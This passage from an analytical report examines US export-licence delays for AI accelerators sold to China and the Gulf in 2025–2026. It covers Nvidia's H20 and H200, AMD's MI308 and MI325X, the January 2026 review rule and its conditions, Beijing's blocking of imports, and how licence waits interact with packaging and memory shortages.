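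This amounts to fewer than two licences a month, compared with about 44 a month over the four years of the Biden administration. The drop shows that BIS has become much stricter towards these companies. It is weak evidence of how fast BIS processes applications, since a refusal can be as quick as an approval, and the figures don't show how many applications BIS refused or left undecided.

There is a good security case for careful review. Once an accelerator has left the country, the US government has little chance of getting it back, and a buyer can use it for years. The government has evidence that buyers conceal where chips are going. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Most people concerned with national security would accept three more months of review if it prevented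 a diversion on that scale. CSIS criticises the waits but also calls rigorous review of sensitive exports deeply necessary.

The Super Micro case supports a licence requirement for Southeast Asia more than it supports long reviews. A longer review improves security only if officials use the time to learn about the buyer, and they learn nothing while an application waits for an officer or a policy decision. Respondents who knew about licensing elsewhere said that most allied countries finish within 60 days, although those countries may review less sensitive goods or check them less thoroughly.

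BIS also does most of its checks on buyers after the goods have shipped. Of the 1,840 checks it completed in fiscal 2025, only 54 took place before shipment. A visit before approval can prevent a diversion, while later checks can uncover one and help to punish it. More visits before approval would lengthen some reviews, but they would benefit security more clearly than leaving the same applications in a queue.

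## Accelerators held up by licensing

Licensing has held up Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China since April 2025, but BIS's review of applications probably accounts for less than half of the wait for Nvidia's chips. The United States took months to settle its policy, and Beijing then discouraged or blocked many of the purchases. Orders from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates waited mainly for governments to agree on terms.

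### The H20 and MI308

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened Hopper chip, to stay below the 2023 US export limits so that it could sell the chip in China without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing on 15 April and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. The actual charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the material.

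The charge was so large because Nvidia had ordered parts months earlier for a chip that few buyers outside China had reason to want. Nvidia did report about $650 million of H20 sales outside China in the next quarter. Those sales let it reverse part of the charge, a benefit of $180 million, according to Fortune (2025).

On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had promised to grant the licences. Reuters reported on 1 August that thousands of licence applications of all kinds were stuck at BIS, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. A week later, after Jensen Huang had met President Trump, news outlets reported that the government had granted the first H20 licences.

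| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since previous event | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | The US government requires a licence | | |
| 14 July | Nvidia says the government has promised licences | 96 | US policy |
| 8 August | News reports of the first licences | 25 | US review |
| 27 August | Nvidia says some customers have licences but it has shipped nothing under them | 19 | Unsettled US terms and Chinese pressure |
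| 26 October | Nvidia's quarter ends with about $50 million of H20 sales | 60 | Chinese pressure and weak demand |

The 25 days of review for the H20 are less than half of BIS's 62-day average for 2025. Nvidia may have filed some applications before July, but the long wait was for the government to reverse its policy, and the backlog does not seem to have delayed the H20 for long after that.

The licences came with an unusual demand from the Trump administration for 15% of the proceeds, but Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August that no regulation had put this into law. Fortune reported that Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

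By then Beijing was also discouraging buyers. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the H20, and Bloomberg reported on 12 August that officials were urging companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. The large orders never came. VectorShift puts H20 sales for the quarter at about $50 million, less than 0.1% of the $57 billion in total revenue that NVIDIA (2025) reported.

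AMD's MI308 went through the same policy change. In April 2025 AMD warned of charges of up to about $800 million, and in July it said the Commerce Department would resume reviewing its licence applications. AMD sold more under its licences than Nvidia did. Its MI308 revenue from China was about $390 million in the last quarter of 2025, nearly eight times Nvidia's H20 sales in the previous quarter, so pressure from Beijing did not stop every purchase.

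### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it is far more powerful than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) extended the policy to similar chips, including AMD's MI325X.

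On 19 December, before the details were out, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The rule that gave such applications a realistic chance of approval took effect on 15 January, 38 days after the announcement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must meet several conditions.

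| Condition | What the exporter must show | Likely effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| US supply | The sale will not delay any US order or divert foundry capacity from US users | The exporter may have to serve US customers first |
| Volume cap | Shipments to China and Macau stay within 50% of the product's US shipments | Exports may have to wait for more US sales |
| Independent testing | A US laboratory with no stake in the deal confirms the chip's specifications | Adds a step before each shipment |
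| Buyer checks | The buyer screens its users, secures the site and lists certain remote users | Depends on how fast the buyer supplies the evidence |

The cap could matter more for AMD than for Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists AMD approvals totaling 300,000 chips. To ship them all, AMD would need to have delivered at least 600,000 of the same model to American customers. Exports of an older chip can also stall at the cap, because the limit rises by one unit for every two more that American customers buy, and many of those customers now want newer models.

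Testing should add less time. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. An exporter can also apply for a license first and supply the certificate before shipment, so testing need not delay the review.

Licensing also lengthens the route to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States before they can go to China. The importer pays a 25% duty when they enter. The law firm suggests that the duty may be a way to collect the government's share of the revenue without breaking a law against charging fees for export licences. Nvidia had faced the same legal problem with the government's 15% share of H20 revenue. Two to four weeks seems a reasonable guess for the detour, including customs and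 testing.

BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, which the new policy does not cover. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

BIS expected the rule to bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That can only cover filling in the form. ArentFox Schiff warns of the cost of gathering the information and expects applications from exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply".

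### From application to approval

Other departments also had to review the applications. By early February the Commerce Department had finished its analysis, but the State Department wanted tougher restrictions on how Chinese buyers could use the chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (Tanna and Mishra, 2026) relays this from the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the discussions. The review was delaying orders as well as deliveries, because Chinese customers were waiting to order until they knew whether they would get licences and on what terms.

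On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, testified in Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China* reported that the department had not approved any sales. If Tom's Hardware is right, US licensing was still holding up sales at that point.

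The next firm date is 11 May, when BIS summarized its approvals. Nvidia's application of 19 December waited at least 67 days if the first approvals came after Peters's testimony, and at most 143 days if it was among those approved by 11 May. Either wait is longer than BIS's average but shorter than the 210-day median for exporters to China in the CSIS survey.

Staff losses may have contributed to the delays. In the spring Tom's Hardware reported that BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and blamed the agency's slow processing for the lack of H200 sales. The delays also affected AMD's MI308 and Nvidia's licences for the Gulf. But staff losses don't explain the State Department's objections, which were about the terms of the sales.

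Reuters reported on 14 May that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. According to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, Nvidia had not delivered any chips, and Beijing had told its technology companies to wait.

### What happened to the 879,868 approved chips

The most detailed account of the approvals is the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), published on 19 November. It reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. J News Network puts the exact figures at 3,444,160 requested and 879,868 approved, or about 26%, in 21 applications.

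The table shows the approvals that EconoTimes lists by buyer, counting subsidiaries with their parent companies.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| Total | 272,000 | 300,000 |

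EconoTimes does not name the buyers approved for the other 308,000 or so chips. The 75,000 limit evidently applied per licence, since ByteDance and Tencent each got approval for twice that many by using both suppliers.

The records list the approved licences as "Approved, not shipped", but that status dates from 11 May, more than six months before the committee published it. On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. In its August forecast, NVIDIA assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the following quarter, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the three months to 25 October.

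At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion would pay for roughly 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, about a tenth of all the approved chips and perhaps a sixth of Nvidia's share. Reports from China point to a similar quantity. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story.

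According to the same story, about 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each chip would have cost $4,000, far too little for an H200. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, some may have arrived through other channels, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high. The figure also exceeds the number of Nvidia chips BIS could have approved by May, which was at most about 580,000, although BIS approved more buyers in July.

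On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. For AMD, the records show approvals but not whether any MI325X reached a Chinese buyer.

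| Date | Event | Days since previous event | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces the new policy | | |
| 15 January 2026 | The rule takes effect | 38 | US rule-making |
| 11 May 2026 | BIS lists approvals for 879,868 chips | 116 | US review |
| 14 July 2026 | Kessler says a few H200s have shipped | 64 | Beijing, and possibly the licence conditions |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping | 126 | Beijing, mainly |

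The United States accounts for the first 154 of these 344 days, or 45%. Nvidia told CNBC that review and licensing took "more than half a year", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's figure is longer than the 154 days from the announcement to the May records, but it could include later approvals in July or the time Nvidia needed to meet the conditions.

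It is less clear how much the review improved security. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, says Nvidia's applications named two companies that he suspects are smuggling fronts, and Inquisitr reports that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. Mast did not say whether BIS had approved sales through the two companies. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, sees the fact that BIS approved only about one chip in four as a sign that it was not approving applications automatically. The approval rate is weak evidence of that, because a company that expects to get less than it asks for has reason to ask for more.

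### Beijing's part

China's position changed several times. In January Beijing agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By May it was telling companies to wait. In July officials told companies they could buy limited quantities for training AI models, with total approvals of perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a report cited by AsiaOne. In November Beijing was still withholding permission for large imports.

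In May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Lutnick has a reason to blame Beijing, since his own department would otherwise get the blame, but the later reports support him.

Few H200s reached China despite strong demand. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that complies with the US export limits. A company that can't get an H200 may buy something else, so a delayed H200 sale may never happen.

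### Orders from the Gulf

Advanced chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have needed a US export licence since late 2023. Both countries want American accelerators, so their orders show how long the US side can take when the importing government is willing.

| Buyer | Agreement | US approval | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company | 13 May 2025, with Nvidia, for a first 18,000 GB300s | 19 November 2025, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | 190 days |
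| G42, an Emirati AI company | 15 May 2025, a US–UAE plan for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi | 19 November 2025, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | 188 days |

The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These intervals run from a public agreement to an approval, not from an application to a decision, so they include time for detailed contracts and talks between governments. The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the first licences under the agreement with the Emirates had followed concrete Emirati plans to invest in the United States, a condition that an exporter can do little to speed up.

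American companies got permission sooner. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had obtained licences in September for its own data centres in the Emirates, seven to eleven weeks before G42 got its licences. US authorities already have legal power over Microsoft, which probably makes it easier to agree on safeguards.

The Commerce Department's November announcement gave no delivery dates. The approval capped how many chips Humain and G42 could buy but did not reserve any, so both companies still depended on Nvidia's supply. According to Tom's Hardware, delays at BIS were still affecting Nvidia's licences for Saudi Arabia and the UAE the following spring.

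### Four causes of a held-up shipment

Strictly defined, a licensing delay is the time between a complete application and a decision. Only slow review fully fits this definition, but companies and news reports often use the term for all four causes in the table.

| Cause | H20 | H200 | Gulf orders | Licensing delay in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule or policy | 96 days | 38 days | None, since the requirement already existed | No |
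| Slow review | 25 days | Up to 116 days | Part of about 190 days | Yes |
| Conditions that take time to meet | The 15% revenue share | Testing, duty, volume cap and buyer checks | Security, reporting and investment | Only if BIS can't decide until the exporter meets them |
| Refusal by the buyer's government | From about August 2025 | From May 2026 at the latest | None | No |

A new export rule can block shipments of chips that are already in production. Nvidia could ship the H20 without a licence on 8 April 2025, but needed one from the next day. More licensing officers would not have shortened the 96-day wait that followed, because the company was waiting for a political decision. The 38-day wait before the H200 rule was similar, except that the change favoured the exporter.

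Time spent meeting licence conditions is only sometimes part of the review. If BIS is waiting for the buyer's list of remote users before it decides, that time is part of the review, even though it may not count towards the 90-day legal limit. If BIS has approved the sale and the chips are at a testing laboratory, the exporter has its licence and is waiting to use it. The volume cap can hold up a shipment for much longer than testing does, even after BIS has finished its work.

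A shipment needs approval from both the US and the buyer's government at the same time. Refusal by the buyer's government is separate from US licensing, but the two can overlap, and they can look the same to a company waiting for its chips. In February 2026, Chinese customers were waiting for Washington before they placed orders. In May, Nvidia had licences, but Beijing would not let the customers buy.

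A short review delay can therefore hold up deliveries for much longer than the delay itself. Faster review would have made little difference for the H20, because even if BIS had issued the licences on 14 July 2025, Nvidia would have had only 17 days before China's regulator summoned it. It might have made more difference for the H200, because Beijing was willing to import several hundred thousand in January 2026, when the US rule had just taken effect. If BIS had approved the first applications within a few weeks, some of those chips might have arrived before Beijing changed its mind.

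## How the delays combine

Delays add up when one has to end before the next can begin. For example, if a respin makes a designer miss its packaging slot, the wait for another slot comes on top of the respin. Shortages of different parts mostly overlap. If the memory is three months late and the packaging slot is four months late, the accelerator is four months late, not seven. A licence review can add to the other delays or overlap with them, depending on when the seller applies.

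Even when two delays overlap, the combined wait can be longer on average than either delay alone. Suppose the waits for memory and packaging each last either two or five months, with equal probability, so that each averages 3.5 months. The accelerator is delayed five months if either wait lasts that long. If the two waits are independent, this happens three times out of four, and the average delay is 4.25 months.

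### Three buyers of the same chip

Suppose an American company sells a new accelerator that takes the best-case 11.4 months from tape-out to delivery. The seller has reserved packaging for an American cloud company's order. An American start-up has no reservation and waits another 3.5 months, the midpoint of the three to four months estimated for such customers in late 2026. A foreign buyer needs an export licence, and the review takes 210 days, or 6.9 months.

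The foreign buyer in this example is not Chinese, because the Bureau of Industry and Security would presume a refusal for a new chip going to China. Its January 2026 policy of case-by-case review for China covers only chips already on sale in the United States. The 210 days are the CSIS median for exporters to China, so they are a slow case for a buyer in Singapore or Saudi Arabia.

| Buyer | When the seller applies for a licence | Added delay | Delivery after tape-out |
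|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company, reserved packaging | No licence needed | None | 11.4 months |
| US start-up, no reservation | No licence needed | 3.5 months | 14.9 months |
| Foreign buyer, reserved packaging | When the servers are finished | 6.9 months | 18.3 months |
| Foreign buyer, reserved packaging | When the volume wafers start | 1.6 months | 13.0 months |
| Foreign buyer, reserved packaging | 210 days before the servers are finished | None | 11.4 months |
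| Foreign buyer, no reservation | When the servers are finished | 10.4 months | 21.8 months |
| Foreign buyer, no reservation | When the volume wafers start | 3.5 months | 14.9 months |

The delay from licensing follows a simple rule:

added delay = review time − time between application and finished servers

If the result is negative, the review adds no delay. The same 210-day review can therefore delay the foreign buyer by seven months or not at all.

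Avoiding the whole delay would be hard. With reserved packaging, the seller would have to apply for the licence about 18.5 weeks after tape-out, while the packager was still assembling the first samples and nobody knew whether the chip worked. With a 62-day review, the seller could wait until volume packaging began, ten weeks before the servers were finished, and still have the licence in time.

A packaging shortage can also mask the effect of a slow licence review. In the last row of the table, the review ends almost two months before the servers are ready, so it adds no delay. Without the packaging queue, this buyer would get its servers only 1.9 months sooner instead of 3.5, because it would then be waiting for the licence.

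### Why sellers apply late

In the CSIS survey, 85% of respondents said they now allow for licensing delays when they plan sales, but a license application requires information that a seller often doesn't have seven months ahead.

The most basic information missing from an export licence application is the buyer's name. An application for China must also list certain remote users, and a cloud company with a half-built data centre may not yet know who they will be.

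Applying early to export to China also limits how many units a seller can request, because the 50% cap is based on its American shipments up to the date of the application. A seller that has shipped 100,000 units in the United States can apply to export 50,000. If it waits until it has shipped 300,000, it can apply for 150,000. It could also apply twice, but the second application would start another review.

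Export rules can change while the chips are in the factory. Suppose a seller had taken an order from a Singaporean company early in 2026 and expected to finish the servers on 20 December. The sale needed no licence until the Bureau of Industry and Security added Singapore to the list on 19 November, and the 30-day protection for shipments already in transit would not cover unfinished servers. If the seller applied for a licence on 19 November, a 210-day review would end in mid-June 2027, about six months after the servers were finished, while a 62-day review would delay them by a month.

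Sometimes even the existing rules are unclear. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) points out that the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign offices had stayed in force since November 2023, despite doubts about enforcement. A seller that misread the government's May 2025 announcement could have had finished chips without having applied for a licence.

A company that builds ahead of demand also risks unsold stock, and it can't name a buyer when it starts the wafers because it decides late which customer gets which chips. Waiting for the orders and the licence before building is safer, but then the delays add up. In July 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia would restart H20 production only once it had enough confirmed orders, and that a restart would take nine months, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025). A 210-day review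 followed by nine months of production takes almost 16 months. Building during the review would save seven months, but if the licence doesn't come, the company risks a loss like Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20.

### How a shortage can block a licence

The January rule links the two causes of delay. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from customers in the United States, "taking into account normal lead times". This applies to orders for any of the company's advanced chips, not only the model it wants to export. A shortage of Blackwell chips in Texas could therefore stop a sale of H200s to Shanghai. The condition still applies after BIS grants the licence, since the exporter promises not to fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay an American one.

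On 14 January, the day before the rule took effect, Representative John Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about this condition (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, praised the condition but warned that the worldwide memory shortage might make it impossible to meet. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia would have to make the rest with HBM3E memory, which its newer GB300 also uses. Moolenaar concluded that the Chinese orders would take memory from American customers.

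An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM3E, and each Blackwell processor in a GB300 has 288. The 1.3 million H200s that Nvidia did not have in stock would therefore need as much memory as about 640,000 of those Blackwell processors. Memory makers can shift their wafers from one product to the other, though the exchange would not be exact because the two use stacks of different heights.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that licensed H200 sales would have "no impact" on its ability to supply American customers, according to Fintool. That is plausible for the 700,000 chips in stock, which already had their memory and packaging, but much less so for new chips, which still need both. The consultancy TechInsights argued in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) that extra Chinese demand competes directly with existing customers when supply is tight.

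Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported Moolenaar's letter as a prediction that tight memory supply would limit the number of licences. Moolenaar wrote only that the shortage "may" prevent exporters from meeting the condition. BIS approved at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips for China by May, fewer than Nvidia was said to have in stock. BIS may have kept the number down because of the shortage, but the limit of 75,000 chips per licence could explain it equally well. There is no public case of BIS refusing a licence because of American supply.

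The condition did not become easier to meet during the year. In August Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said she expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). A company that short of supply needs a generous reading of "normal lead times" to certify that its exports delay no American customers. It can argue that a year's wait is not a delay if American customers normally wait that long, but if BIS measures against the shorter waits before the shortage, almost any export of newly made chips would break the condition. The condition did not block all exports, since Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October.

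Security policy can also prolong the memory shortage. In July, Moolenaar and Representative George Whitesides urged Lutnick, for security reasons, not to let American companies buy memory chips from Chinese makers, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026). Chinese memory would have added to American supply and so made the January condition easier to satisfy.

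### What a late delivery costs

An accelerator that arrives seven months late does as much work per hour as it would have done on time. But by then, other buyers have more and better ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, a shipment that is m months late makes up a smaller share of the quarter's sales than it would have on time:

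relative share = 2^(−m/9)

After a seven-month delay, a shipment that would have been 1% of the computing power sold in its original quarter is only 0.58% of the computing power sold in the quarter it arrives. The buyer would need 1.7 times as much computing power to get back to 1%.

| Delay | Relative share if sales double every 9 months | Relative share if sales double every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
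| 1.6 months | 88% | 91% |
| 3.5 months | 76% | 82% |
| 7 months | 58% | 67% |
| 10.4 months | 45% | 55% |

The last column is included because growth may be slowing. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Its data end in July, before Nvidia had recorded any sales of Rubin.

The effect of losing part of an accelerator's working life to delays depends on the buyer. A company competing to train a large model may fall well behind its rivals, while a bank that needs a fixed amount of computing loses only the months of use. If the bank retires its accelerators on a fixed date four years after they were due, a seven-month delay removes about 15% of their working life.

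The main risk for sellers is that the buyer buys from someone else. In the CSIS survey, 54% of respondents said they had lost business or contracts because of licensing delays, and several had stopped pursuing certain sales. Respondents also reported inventory holding costs (42%) and penalties paid for late delivery (12%).

Prices do not always fall with age, however. In October 2026 a Chinese university's procurement results listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, a little over $60,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The threefold rise in quoted server prices is further evidence of this, although EconoTimes cautions that a quote doesn't prove a sale. If few other chips are available when a late one finally arrives, the seller may earn more from it than if it had arrived on time. In that case the buyer both waits longer and pays more.

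### Delayed output and redirected output

A packaging shortage limits the world's supply of accelerators, so if TSMC gives one customer more capacity, another gets less. During a licence delay, factories can keep working and the chips can go to other buyers, so the world total may stay the same.

In the three-buyer example, suppose the foreign buyer's servers are finished but the licence is still seven months away. The seller can send those servers to the start-up, which then gets its order 11.4 months after tape-out instead of 14.9. If the seller waits for the licence before it starts building replacements, new wafers, packaging, assembly and shipping take another 24 weeks. The foreign buyer then gets its servers about 23.6 months after tape-out, so the seven-month review delays its order by a year.

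After the United States began requiring an export licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia cancelled orders and gave up its reserved slots at TSMC, according to TrendForce, which cited Reuters and The Information. Dunya News, drawing on the same original story, reported that TSMC then used those lines to make other chips for other customers. The government reversed its policy after about three months, but by then new H20s would have taken up to nine months to make.

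Nvidia had enough H20s in stock to reduce the effect of the missing factory slots. TrendForce put the stock at 600,000 to 700,000 chips in late July 2025 and reported that Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 more, but The Information had reported that Nvidia did not plan to restart production. Chinese demand soon collapsed, so Nvidia probably lost few sales because of the missing slots.

Redirecting the finished H20s was harder. Nvidia sold $650 million of H20s outside China, all to one customer, according to NVIDIA (2025). At an assumed $12,000 each, that is about 54,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number left in stock.

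In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved its capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*. Nvidia had said the week before that it had US licences for "small amounts" of H200s. According to Asia Times, Nvidia reportedly made the change because it could not stay in regulatory limbo between the United States and China. If the report is right, Nvidia moved factory capacity because of uncertainty over approvals, even after the first licences had arrived.

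It is less clear how many extra Rubin chips this produced. The H200 uses a 4 nm process and Rubin a 3 nm one, so TSMC could not make Rubin wafers on the same line without converting some of the equipment. The H200 and Rubin probably also need different versions of CoWoS. Part of the change may have been to Nvidia's orders rather than to what particular machines were making. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and neither company commented at the time.

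A licensing delay reduces the world's working supply of chips, just as a packaging shortage would, while finished chips sit unused in storage. In November, Reuters reported a stock of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Chinese customers could not use them, and nobody else was using them. Moving them may not be simple, because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China and sending the chips to a third country could require another authorisation.

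A seller can therefore redirect supply most easily before it has made the chips, and has the fewest options once they are in a foreign warehouse. Redirecting supply doesn't shorten the overall queue, which requires more capacity. In November NVIDIA (2026) announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, including expanded production at existing factories.
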